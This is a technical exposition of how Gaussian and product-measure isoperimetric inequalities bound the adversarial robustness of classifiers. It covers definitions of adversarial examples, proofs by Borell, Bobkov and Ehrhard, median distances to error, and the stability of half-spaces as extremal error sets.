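# Gaussian and product-measure isoperimetry as a limit on adversarial robustness

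## Error sets, expansions and what counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The input is usually an image, and a person sees no difference between the altered copy and the original, which the classifier labels correctly. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. This led some researchers to ask whether part of the weakness comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data, in which case no choice of classifier would remove that part.

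The oldest isoperimetric inequality is about regions in the plane. Among all regions of a given area, the disc has the shortest boundary, so it gains the least area when a thin border is added around it. The versions used here replace area with probability. They give a lower bound on how much the probability of a set grows when we add every point within distance ε of it. For the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, this bound limits how far typical inputs can be from a mistake. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's design or training.

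The argument reached machine learning in 2018. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied it to data on spheres. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applied it to images generated from Gaussian vectors, and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) to data in a high-dimensional cube. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) then stated it for every space in which sets of probability one half expand quickly.

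### Sets and their expansions

An input x is a list of n numbers. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, n is 3,072. The data distribution μ assigns a probability, or measure, to every set of inputs. Write c(x) for the true label of x and f(x) for the label that the classifier f gives it. The error set is

E = {x : f(x) ≠ c(x)},

and its measure μ(E) is the error rate.

The size of a change depends on how one measures it. The ℓp distance between x and x′ is (Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|^p)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, and the ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates that changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification of robustness. The norm matters because a change of 8/255 in every coordinate of a CIFAR-10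 image, a common budget in experiments, has ℓ∞ size 0.03, ℓ2 size 1.74 and ℓ0 size 3,072.

The ε-expansion A_ε of a set A consists of all points within distance ε of some point of A. How much larger it is than A depends on the shape of A. For example, suppose the data is spread evenly over a square of side 1 and A fills 1% of the square. If A is a strip 0.01 wide along one edge, its expansion by ε = 0.05 fills 6% of the square. If A is instead ten evenly spaced strips, each 0.001 wide, its expansion by the same ε fills the whole square. If A is a quarter-disc of the same area in a corner, its expansion fills only about 2%.

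The concentration function takes the slowest-growing shape:

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ α }.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) uses this form. A set that attains the minimum is called an extremal set. Older texts fix α at 1/2 and use the same name for 1 − h(1/2, ε), the measure left outside the expansion.

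With these definitions the general argument is short. Draw x at random from μ and let an adversary move it by at most ε. The adversary can reach an error exactly when x lies in E_ε. The share of data at risk is therefore μ(E_ε), and

μ(E_ε) ≥ h(μ(E), ε).

The right-hand side depends on f only through its error rate. The remaining step is to find h, or a lower bound on it, for a particular distribution and distance. An exact formula exists for Gaussian data and ℓ2 distance. The median distance to error is the value of ε at which μ(E_ε) reaches one half. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this median as its summary, while Gilmer and colleagues use the mean distance.

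The error rate alone cannot give a better bound. For any set of measure α, some classifier is wrong on exactly that set, so there are classifiers whose error sets expand by an amount arbitrarily close to the smallest possible. The intrinsic robustness, which is the highest share of points that a classifier with error rate at least α can keep safe, is therefore 1 − h(α, ε). As Prescott and colleagues point out, this does not mean that a learning algorithm could find such a classifier. The argument shows that an error exists nearby, but finding it may take more computation than any adversary has.

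Often we know only how sets of measure one half expand, while a good classifier's error set E is much smaller. Mahloujifar and colleagues handle this case in two steps. First, they assume that expanding any set of measure at least 1/2 by b₁ covers all but a share δ of the data, and that μ(E) is greater than δ. Then E_b₁, the set of points within b₁ of E, must have measure above 1/2. If it did not, the points outside it would form a set S of measure at least 1/2, all of them farther than b₁ from E. The expansion of S by b₁ would then miss all of E, which is impossible because it misses at most δ and μ(E) is greater than δ. Second, expanding E_b₁ by a further b₂ reaches nearly all the data, so starting from a small error set adds b₁ to the distance required.

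### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

So far, an adversarial example has meant an input that the classifier gets wrong. Other authors define the term differently, which changes the set whose expansion the inequality bounds. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions by what they compare with f(x′), the classifier's label for the perturbed input.

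Under the error-region definition, x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the classifier mislabels x′ itself. Prescott et al. and Mahloujifar et al. both use this definition. The set to expand is the error set E, whose measure is the error rate, for example 0.01. The definition assumes that every input has one correct label, even inputs that never occur in the data, so it does not cover problems in which the label is partly random.

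Shafahi and colleagues count x′ as adversarial if f(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that its label differs from the true class of the original point x. Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance definition, because the classifier's task is to recover the label of x from a corrupted copy. For a point of class i, the set to expand is everything that f labels as something other than i. With ten labels that take up equal volume, this set fills 90% of the space before expansion, and the theorem requires only half. The argument starts from a measure of at least 1/2 however accurate the classifier is, so the error rate does not appear in the bound. The inequalities for the cube apply to volume, but the data of class i may be spread unevenly over the cube. Shafahi and colleagues therefore multiply the volume of the safe region by U_i, the largest value of the class's probability density, and the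 guarantee weakens as U_i grows.

Fawzi and colleagues leave the true label out altogether. Under their prediction-change definition x′ counts if f(x′) ≠ f(x). Let pᵢ be the share of data that f labels i. The inputs with any other label have measure 1 − pᵢ, and their expansion has measure at least h(1 − pᵢ, ε). Subtracting the inputs that were in the set from the start leaves the points of region i that an adversary can push out of it. Summed over the labels, the share of data whose label can change is at least

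Σᵢ [h(1 − pᵢ, ε) − (1 − pᵢ)].

For two equally likely labels, this equals 2h(1/2, ε) − 1. Their theorem replaces h with the Gaussian formula and adds a map from Gaussian vectors to images.

The literature does not always distinguish these usages. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues under prediction change, although the theorem's definition refers to the true class. The difference matters little here, because the two readings differ only for points that f already gets wrong, and the theorem counts those points as failures anyway.

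### The perfect classifier

If f is perfect, its error set is empty, and so is any expansion of that set. Under the error-region definition, no perturbation can then succeed, and the inequality gives no limit on robustness. The bounds of Shafahi and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues are unchanged. But when f equals c, both of their conditions become c(x′) ≠ c(x), which means that the adversary has moved the input into a different true class and the classifier has labelled it correctly. For example, suppose the left half of the square is one class and the right half is the other. A point that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 on the horizontal axis correctly gets a new label.

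Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that covering perfect classifiers removes a limitation. It makes the theorem more general, but for a perfect classifier the bound measures how close the true classes are to one another, which is hard to call a defect of the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence and extend it to people. They argue that if a smooth map from high-dimensional Gaussian vectors generated natural images, small changes would fool human vision too, so if human vision withstands such changes, no generator of that kind describes natural images. Diochnos and colleagues took the perfect classifier as a reason to make the error-region definition their default.

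The definitions agree under two conditions. If no change of size ε alters the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If f also classifies the original input correctly, the prediction-change definition coincides with them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expect both conditions to hold nearly always for accurate image classifiers and small perturbations, which is reasonable for photographs.

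The prediction-change definition can fail badly elsewhere, as Diochnos and colleagues showed with rules on strings of random bits. Suppose the true label is 1 when five particular bits are all 1, and the learned rule requires those five and fifteen more to be 1. The learned rule is wrong on about 3% of strings. Changing its prediction typically takes about ten bit flips, half of the twenty bits it checks. Making it wrong only requires setting the five relevant bits to 1, which takes two or three flips on average. The learned rule looks robust under prediction change because it still outputs 0 after the true label has become 1.

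The choice of definition matters most at distances where the isoperimetric inequality is strong for the whole distribution, because perturbations of that size can change the true label of most points. Suppose that for some ε every set of measure 0.01 expands to cover at least 90% of the data. Larger sets expand to cover at least as much, so with two equally likely true classes, the expansion of each class also covers at least 90%. Each expansion misses at most 10% of the data, so at least 80% of the data lie within ε of a point with a different true label.

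Applying the inequality within a single class avoids this. Gilmer and colleagues did so with two classes, each a sphere in 500 dimensions, with a shared centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their attack kept every perturbed point on its own sphere, so the true label could not change. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Of all error sets of a given size on a sphere, a cap grows most slowly when expanded. On the inner sphere, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins only about 0.1 above the equator, and most of the surface lies near the equator, so most points are close to even this error set. A simpler network with quadratic units learned the task perfectly from 50 million points,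 so it had no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but it did have them when trained on only one million points.

### The two data models and their scales

Most of the theorems concern one of two distributions, and whether a given ε is small or large depends on the typical distances in each.

In the Gaussian model, the n coordinates are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance σ². Each squared coordinate has mean σ², so the squared length of the vector has mean nσ² and the length is close to σ√n. Fawzi and colleagues bound the mean length between √(n − 1) and √n for σ = 1. With n = 3,072, a typical vector has length about 55.4σ, and two independent vectors are about σ√(2n), or 78σ, apart.

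In the cube model every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values do after rescaling. The simplest distribution on the cube is uniform. Two independent uniform numbers have a mean squared difference of 1/6, so two random points are about √(n/6) apart in ℓ2 distance. For n = 3,072 that is 22.6, while the cube's longest diagonal is √n = 55.4. In ℓ∞ distance the same points are less than 1 apart, but almost certainly more than 0.9.

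These scales suggest why high dimension favours the adversary. If the error set is a slab 0.01 thick along one face of the cube, every point of the cube is within 0.99 of it in any number of dimensions, while the typical ℓ2 distance between two points grows like √n. The cube theorem extends this to error sets of every shape, with different constants. The adversary loses this advantage in ℓ∞ distance, because 0.99 is nearly the width of the whole cube.

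Papers use different units, so equivalent results can look unrelated. Gilmer and colleagues bound the distance to an error by a multiple of 1/√n on a sphere of radius 1. For a Gaussian vector of length about √n, the corresponding distance is a constant. Mahloujifar and colleagues count how many of the n coordinates change and obtain a multiple of √n. In each case, the ratio of the perturbation to the size of the space is of order 1/√n, and 1/√n is about 2% when n is 3,072.

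## The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and the distance to the nearest error

For Gaussian data and ℓ2 distance, the concentration function has an exact formula. Sudakov and Tsirelson published it in Russian in 1974, and Borell (1975), in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space*, proved it independently. Take σ = 1 for now, and write γ(A) for the Gaussian measure of a set A in n dimensions. They proved that

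if γ(A) = Φ(a), then γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε) for every ε ≥ 0.

If a set has measure Φ(a), its expansion by ε has measure at least Φ(a + ε). For a set of measure 1%, a is −2.33, so its expansion by 1 has measure at least Φ(−1.33), which is 9%. The lower bound rises to 37% for an expansion by 2, 75% for 3 and 95% for 4.

Half-spaces attain these values. The points whose first coordinate is at most a have measure Φ(a), because that coordinate is itself a standard normal variable. Expanding this half-space by ε moves its boundary from a to a + ε, so h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε) in any number of dimensions.

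### The boundary form

An equivalent inequality concerns only very thin expansions. The boundary measure of A is the rate at which its measure starts to grow,

γ⁺(A) = lim inf (γ(A_ε) − γ(A))/ε as ε → 0,

and it corresponds to the perimeter of a region in the plane. Let φ be the standard normal density and I(t) = φ(Φ⁻¹(t)). The boundary form, which Latała reviews in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, is

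γ⁺(A) ≥ I(γ(A)).

The function I is zero at t = 0 and t = 1 and has its maximum, 0.40, at t = 1/2. At t = 0.01 it equals 0.027, so a set of measure 1% initially grows at a rate of at least 2.7 percentage points per unit of distance.

Integrating the boundary form over ε gives back the first form. Let a(ε) = Φ⁻¹(γ(A_ε)). Expanding A_ε a little further is the same as expanding A by a little more than ε, so the chain rule gives

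a′(ε) = γ⁺(A_ε)/φ(a(ε)) ≥ I(γ(A_ε))/φ(a(ε)) = 1.

The last equality holds because I(γ(A_ε)) is φ(a(ε)) by definition. Since a(ε) increases at a rate of at least 1, a(ε) ≥ a(0) + ε, which is the theorem. The measure of A_ε may jump at some values of ε, but only upwards, so the inequality still holds. The converse follows by subtracting γ(A) from both sides of the first form, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero.

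### Bobkov's proof

Bobkov (1997), in *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube*, derived the boundary form from an inequality about two numbers. His elementary proof shows why the result does not depend on the number of dimensions.

**Two points.** For all p and q between 0 and 1,

I((p + q)/2) ≤ ½√(I(p)² + ((p − q)/2)²) + ½√(I(q)² + ((p − q)/2)²).

With p = 0 and q = 1, for example, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.5. Now think of p and q as the values of a function f at the two outcomes of a fair coin, −1 and +1. The mean of f is (p + q)/2, and its slope ∇f has size |p − q|/2. Writing E for the mean over the coin, the inequality becomes

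I(E f) ≤ E √(I(f)² + |∇f|²).

A Taylor expansion, which *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) also uses, shows how the Gaussian function I arises from the two-point inequality. Put p = c + x and q = c − x. For small x, the right side of the inequality exceeds the left by about x²(I(c)I″(c) + 1)/(2I(c)), so any function I that satisfies the inequality must have I·I″ ≥ −1. The function I(t) = φ(Φ⁻¹(t)) has I·I″ = −1. Bobkov showed that it is the largest continuous function that satisfies the two-point inequality and vanishes at 0 and 1.

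For larger x, he squared the inequality twice to remove the roots. It then remains to show that D² ≤ 8I(c)²S, where

D = I(c + x)² − I(c − x)² and S = I(c + x)² + I(c − x)² + 2x² − 2I(c)².

The square of I′ is convex, so S ≥ 2I′(c)²x². The ratio D/x is largest in absolute value in the limit as x approaches zero, where it equals 4I(c)I′(c). Therefore D² ≤ 16I(c)²I′(c)²x² ≤ 8I(c)²S.

Now let f depend on n independent fair coins, and define |∇f|² as one quarter of the sum of the squared changes in f from flipping each coin separately. Bobkov proved that the inequality holds for every n with the same function I by adding one coin at a time.

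Suppose that it holds for n coins. Split a function of n + 1 coins into f₀ and f₁ according to the outcome of the new coin, and let p and q be their means. When the new coin shows −1, the expression under the root is u² + v², with u² = I(f₀)² + |∇f₀|² and v = |f₀ − f₁|/2. The triangle inequality gives

E √(u² + v²) ≥ √((E u)² + (E v)²).

By assumption E u is at least I(p), and E v is at least |p − q|/2. The same argument applies to f₁ when the new coin shows +1. The average of the two cases is at least the right side of the two-point inequality for p and q, which is at least I((p + q)/2). Since (p + q)/2 is the mean of f, the inequality holds for n + 1 coins with the same constant.

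This step uses the independence of the coins. *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature* (2026) replaces independence with curvature conditions, which limit how strongly the coordinates depend on one another. It obtains a similar inequality for other distributions on the corners of the cube.

The inequality for coins extends to Gaussian vectors through the central limit theorem. We replace each Gaussian coordinate with the sum of k coins divided by √k, which converges to a standard normal variable as k grows. Flipping one coin moves the coordinate by 2/√k and changes a smooth function f by about 2f′/√k. One quarter of the square of that change is about f′²/k, so the k coins together contribute about f′² to |∇f|². In the limit, the discrete slope becomes the ordinary gradient, and the inequality holds for smooth functions of a Gaussian vector in any dimension.

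**From functions to sets.** For a closed set A, let f equal 1 on A and fall linearly to 0 at distance δ from it. Its gradient has length at most 1/δ and is zero outside the shell between A and A_δ, so the mean of |∇f| is at most (γ(A_δ) − γ(A))/δ. Since √(s² + t²) ≤ s + t for non-negative s and t,

I(E f) ≤ E I(f) + E |∇f|.

As δ shrinks to zero, the mean of f tends to γ(A), and E I(f) tends to zero because I(0) = I(1) = 0 and f takes values other than 0 and 1 only in the shell. This leaves I(γ(A)) ≤ γ⁺(A).

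### Proofs from the sphere and by symmetrisation

Borell's proof starts from the sphere. Poincaré had observed that if a point is drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, the distribution of its first n coordinates approaches the n-dimensional standard normal as N grows. A set A in n dimensions corresponds to the set of points on the sphere whose first n coordinates lie in A. By a theorem of Lévy and Schmidt, that set expands at least as fast as a cap of the same measure, and we can choose the cap to be all points whose first coordinate is below some threshold. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so the expansion on the sphere contains only points that project into A_ε. As N goes to infinity, the bound becomes Φ(a + ε) and the cap becomes a half-space, which is where the half-spaces in the inequality come from. The hard part is the theorem about spheres,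 which Bobkov's proof does not need. Ehrhard (1981) wrote out the spherical argument in detail in *Une démonstration de l'inégalité de Borell*.

Ehrhard then found a proof that stays in Gaussian space. His symmetrisation replaces the slices of a set with half-lines or half-spaces of the same Gaussian measure. This keeps the measure of the set, does not make it expand faster, and brings it step by step closer to a half-space. As Latała describes, the same method gave Ehrhard a stronger inequality for convex sets A and B and any λ between 0 and 1:

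Φ⁻¹(γ(λA + (1 − λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(γ(A)) + (1 − λ)Φ⁻¹(γ(B)).

Here λA + (1 − λ)B is the set of all points λx + (1 − λ)y with x in A and y in B. Latała had extended this to the case where only one of the sets is convex. The isoperimetric inequality for any A follows by taking B to be a ball of radius ε/(1 − λ), replacing A with A/λ, and letting λ tend to 1.

### The median distance to error

Let E again be the error set, and let μ now stand for the error rate, with μ below one half. For general σ, all distances scale by σ, so the share of inputs within ε of an error is at least

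Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

This reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is positive because μ is below one half. The median distance to error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when E is a half-space. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, several trained classifiers came close to this limit when measured on noisy images. For any other share s of the inputs, the same calculation gives a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(μ)).

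The table gives the bounds for several error rates. The percentages compare the median distance with 55.4σ, the typical norm when n = 3,072.

| Error rate | Median distance to error, at most | Share of the typical norm | Distance within which 99% of inputs have an error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 2.3% | 3.61σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.2% | 4.65σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 5.6% | 5.42σ |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 6.7% | 6.05σ |
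| One in a million | 4.75σ | 8.6% | 7.08σ |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 10.8% | 8.32σ |

The second and fourth columns would be the same for any n. A half-space restricts a single coordinate, which has standard deviation σ in any dimension, and every other error set of the same measure expands at least as fast. The typical norm of the noise, however, grows like σ√n. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* illustrates this with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, for which the distance is 0.23. In three dimensions a typical noise vector has length about 0.17, so 0.23 is a large perturbation. In 3,072 dimensions the typical length is 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the error. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the bound at a 1% error rate is 0.6% of the typical norm.

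These percentages assume equal variance in every direction. Borell's theorem also covers Gaussian distributions with unequal variances, if we replace the ball of radius ε with an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to the standard deviations. The median bound therefore still holds when σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. But if the direction with the largest variance has a tenth of the total variance, the bound at a 1% error rate is 2.33 × √0.1, or 74% of the typical norm, however many coordinates there are. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the table is a better guide to random noise than to photographs.

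The bound also applies to typical points, not to the centre of the distribution. This matters when the Gaussian distribution consists of noisy copies of one image x₀. If a classifier is wrong only on the 1% of copies that lie farthest from x₀, then with n = 3,072 the errors begin about 57σ from x₀, but the median noisy copy is about 1.7σ from an error. So a nearby error for most noisy copies does not imply a nearby error for the clean image. It does for a linear classifier, because the distance from x₀ to the decision boundary is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

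### The cost of extra distance

If the median distance to the nearest error is tσ, the error rate is at most Φ(−t), which is 16% for t = 1, 2.3% for t = 2 and 0.13% for t = 3. Increasing the median distance from 1σ to 2σ lowers this limit by a factor of about 7, from 2σ to 3σ by a factor of about 17, and from 5σ to 6σ by a factor of about 290. For the median distance to reach 10% of the typical norm with n = 3,072, the error rate could be at most about 1.5 in 100 million.

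The bound −Φ⁻¹(μ) grows very slowly as μ decreases because the normal density falls like e^(−t²/2). For small μ, the bound is roughly √(2 ln(1/μ)). The boundary form of the inequality leads to the same conclusion, because a rare set expands faster in proportion to its size. A half-space of measure 1% initially grows at 2.7 times its own measure per σ, and a half-space of measure one in a million at 4.9 times.

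A low error rate is necessary for a large median distance to the nearest error, but it is not sufficient, because the neighborhood of a scattered error set grows faster with distance than that of a half-space of the same measure.

### Where the measure of the expanded set comes from

The theorem requires a lower bound on μ, the measure of the error set, and test error is the most direct source of one. A classifier that gets 1% of a large Gaussian sample wrong has an error set of measure close to 1%. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because if the true rate were 0.1%, the median bound would rise by only 0.76σ. A test without any mistakes gives only an upper bound on μ, and it can miss errors that exist. For example, only an attack revealed the errors of the network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres.

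Class balance can supply the measure when the error rate is unknown. Under the prediction-change definition, the set to expand has measure at least one half for every label, provided that no label covers more than half of the data. With σ = 1, Fawzi and colleagues deduce that at least a share

1 − √(π/2) e^(−ε²/2)

of all Gaussian vectors lie within ε of a vector with a different label. At ε = 2 this is 83%. The exact formula from the isoperimetric inequality gives 95% for two equally likely labels, so their simpler expression loses some strength.

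More labels make the distances shorter. With two equally likely labels, half of the vectors are within 0.67 of a change of label. With ten labels, at least half are within 0.36, and with a thousand, at least half are within 0.20. These distances are much smaller than those in the table because the expansion starts from most of the space instead of a small error set. But they are distances to a change of label, which need not be an error.

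Symmetry is a third source, which *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses for networks with random, untrained weights. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions of its input. Here the input x₀ has n positions with d numbers, or channels, at each, and the sign of the output f(x₀) is the predicted label. Rotating the space of channels does not change the distribution of the first layer's random weights. Independent Gaussian weights, a standard choice at the start of training, have this property.

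The proof keeps x₀ fixed and treats the network as random. Rotating the weights of the first layer has the same effect as rotating the channels of the input in the opposite direction. So a random network applied to x₀ behaves like a fixed network applied to a randomly rotated copy of x₀. The proof then examines how the positive and negative outputs are distributed over the rotated copies.

Suppose that every activation function s, the non-linear function each layer applies to its sums, is odd, meaning that s(−x) = −s(x). Then f(−x) = −f(x). If d is even, the map from x to −x is a rotation, so positive and negative outputs have equal measure among the rotated copies. If the output is also never zero, each sign has measure one half. This requires no assumption about accuracy or data.

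The expansion then takes place in the group of rotations of d-dimensional space, where the distance between two rotations is the ℓ2 distance between their matrices. Daniely uses the bound that a set of rotations with measure m has an ε-expansion of measure at least

1 − exp(−(d − 2)ε²m²/8).

With m = 1/2, the expansions of the positive and the negative set each miss at most exp(−(d − 2)ε²/32) of the rotations. Any rotation in both expansions gives a copy of x₀ close to outputs of both signs. To convert distances between rotations into distances between inputs, Daniely multiplies by the spectral norm of x₀. This is the largest factor by which x₀, written as a d × n matrix, can stretch a vector, and it is at most the ordinary norm. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32) over the weights, either f(x₀) is exactly zero or an input with the opposite sign lies within

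τ × (spectral norm of x₀)/√(d − 2).

For a probability of 90%, τ must be 9.8. A fully connected network treats its whole input as one position, so d can be 3,072, which makes the distance 18% of the norm of x₀. In a convolutional network, d counts only the channels at each position. With 512 channels, the distance is at most 43% of the norm, and it can be much smaller when the positions contain very different vectors. A colour photograph has three channels, and the theorem does not cover odd d. Even if it did, the formula would give a distance larger than the norm of the image with so few channels.

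The rotation bound is also weaker than the Gaussian one for sets of small measure m. To cover a given share of the space, ε must grow in proportion to 1/m, while in Gaussian space it grows only like √(2 ln(1/m)). The difference matters little when symmetry provides a measure of one half, but it matters for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is not odd. For those networks, Daniely shows that both signs almost certainly have measure at least 1/log d among the rotated copies if the depth is constant and every layer has enough channels. The guaranteed distance then grows by a factor of order log d. Earlier proofs for fully connected networks showed that gradient steps find such perturbations, but Daniely's argument gives no method for finding them.

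## Why half-spaces are the most robust error sets for Gaussian data

The half-space that restricts the first coordinate attains the bound of the Gaussian inequality, and so does a half-space facing in any other direction. Take a vector w of length 1 and let H be the set of points with w·x ≤ a. A move of length ε lowers w·x by at most ε, and a move straight along −w lowers it by exactly ε, so

H_ε = {x : w·x ≤ a + ε}.

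With σ = 1, w·x is a standard normal variable for every such w, so H and H_ε have measures Φ(a) and Φ(a + ε).

Among error sets of equal measure, the same half-space has the smallest expansion at every ε, so it has the largest mean distance to error and the largest distance at every percentile, including the median.

### Uniqueness

Borell's proof leaves open whether other sets do as well as half-spaces, as *On the isoperimetric problem in Euclidean space with density* points out. Ehrhard's inequality for convex sets doesn't settle the question directly either, because its two sides are equal whenever A and B are the same convex set. *The equality cases of the Ehrhard-Borell inequality* (2017) finds all the equality cases of a more general version, whose two weights need not add up to 1. For most weights, equality requires A and B to be parallel half-spaces.

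According to Mossel and Neeman's *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012), Ehrhard showed about a decade after the original isoperimetric theorem that any sufficiently regular set with the smallest possible boundary measure for its Gaussian measure is a half-space. Carlen and Kerce extended this to all measurable sets in 2001, up to differences of measure zero.

Carlen and Kerce's argument blurs the set with noise. Let f equal 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, let Y be a standard Gaussian vector, and let P_t f(x) be the mean of f at the random point e^(−t)x + √(1 − e^(−2t))Y. Write h_t = Φ⁻¹(P_t f). For the half-space H,

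h_t(x) = (a − e^(−t) w·x)/√(1 − e^(−2t)),

which is a linear function of x. For a general set, let δ = γ⁺(A) − I(γ(A)) be the amount by which the boundary measure exceeds the minimum. Carlen and Kerce showed that δ is at least

∫₀^∞ E [φ(h_t) ‖∇²h_t‖² / (1 + |∇h_t|²)^(3/2)] dt,

where ∇²h_t is the matrix of second derivatives and its squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. If δ is zero, the second derivatives must vanish, so h_t is linear for every positive t. Letting t shrink to zero removes the blur and leaves a half-space.

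An adversary can exploit errors that have measure zero. If we add every point whose coordinates are all rational to a half-space of errors, the measure of the error set stays the same, but its expansion by any positive ε is the whole space. Sampling would almost surely never find the added errors.

McGonagle and Ross proved a local version of uniqueness. Half-spaces are the only smooth sets whose boundary measure can't be reduced by a small deformation that preserves total measure. *A Variational Proof of Robust Gaussian Noise Stability* (Heilman, 2021) extended this to noise stability, the probability that two correlated Gaussian vectors both land in the set.

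### Nearly extremal sets

No real classifier will have an exact half-space as its error set, so it matters how close to a half-space a nearly extremal set must be. Let Δ be the measure of the region where a set disagrees with the best-matching half-space of equal measure. Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli had shown that Δ is at most C√δ, but their C depended on the number of dimensions in a way they could not bound. Mossel and Neeman gave the first bound that is the same in every dimension:

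Δ ≤ C/√(log(1/δ)).

This is a slow rate. Even if C were 1, a disagreement of at most 10% would require δ to be below e^(−100). Eldan (2013), in *A two-sided estimate for the Gaussian noise stability deficit*, came within a logarithmic factor of the square-root rate without any dependence on dimension. Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin (2014), in *Sharp dimension free quantitative estimates for the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, removed the logarithm and gave an explicit constant. For a set of measure Φ(s), their result is

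Δ² ≤ 302 (1 + s²) e^(−s²/2) δ.

The proof by Barchiesi and colleagues uses the barycentre of the set, which is the integral of x over the set with respect to the Gaussian measure. Among sets of a given measure, half-spaces have the barycentre farthest from the origin. They therefore minimised the boundary measure plus a small multiple of the squared length of the barycentre. The first term is smaller for a set pushed out in one direction, and the second is smaller for a set balanced around the origin. They showed that if the multiple is below a threshold that does not depend on the dimension, every minimiser consists of parallel strips. This leaves a one-dimensional problem, which a half-line solves.

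The square-root rate cannot be improved, but the constant is far too large for practical use. Any two sets of measure 1% disagree on at most 2% of the data, so the bound is informative only when it is below 2%. This requires the boundary measure to be within about 0.01% of its minimum.

Small sets can also have nearly minimal boundaries without resembling a half-space. Suppose the error set consists of two half-spaces, x₁ ≤ −2.58 and x₁ ≥ 2.58, each of measure 0.5%. Their total boundary measure is only 8.5% above the minimum for a set of measure 1%, although half of the set lies outside the best-matching half-space. For a total measure of one in a million, the excess is 2.7%. The median distance to the error set changes more. At a measure of 1%, it is 1.90, compared with 2.33 for a single half-space, because both pieces grow as ε increases.

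Barchiesi and Julin (2016), in *Robustness of the Gaussian concentration inequality and the Brunn-Minkowski inequality*, proved a stability result for the expansion itself, which is the quantity that an adversary cares about. If E has measure Φ(s), then

γ(E_ε) − Φ(s + ε) ≥ c e^(s²) e^(−(|s| + ε + 4)²/2) ε Δ²,

with the same c in every dimension. The main step in the proof is that an expanding half-space can never completely cover the expansion of a different set of equal measure. Points of E that start outside the half-space produce points of E_ε that remain outside the expanded half-space. The two sets therefore continue to disagree as they grow, and the stability of the boundary form applies at each stage.

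Barchiesi and Julin's proof gives a value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for c. For a set of measure 1/2 and ε = 1, the guaranteed difference is less than 10⁻¹¹, even if the set is as far from a half-space as possible. But the slab |x₁| ≤ 0.67, which has measure 1/2, expands to 91%, while the half-space expands to 84%.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) extended stability to classifiers in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. They studied two normally distributed classes of points on a line, and classifiers whose decision regions are unions of intervals longer than 2ε. They proved that the error rate under attack is at least the lowest error rate possible without an attack, plus a term that grows with the square of each region's disagreement with a half-line. They conclude that a deep network's ability to form complicated regions brings no clear benefit in this setting. The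 theorem supports this only weakly, because every classifier's error rate under attack is higher than the lowest attack-free rate. A classifier's error rate under attack can therefore be close to the best achievable and still exceed the lowest attack-free rate by enough that the theorem allows its regions to differ greatly from half-lines.

### Other shapes of measure 1%

An error set that is not a half-space can lose much more robustness than the minimum the stability theorems guarantee. The table compares error sets of measure 1%.

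| Error set | Median distance to error | Share of data within distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 2.33 | 9% |
| Two opposite half-spaces | 1.90 | 12% |
| Outside of a large centred ball, high dimension | 1.64 | 18% |
| Thin slab through the centre | 0.66 | 69% |
| Parallel slabs 0.001 wide, spaced 0.1 apart | 0.02 | 100% |

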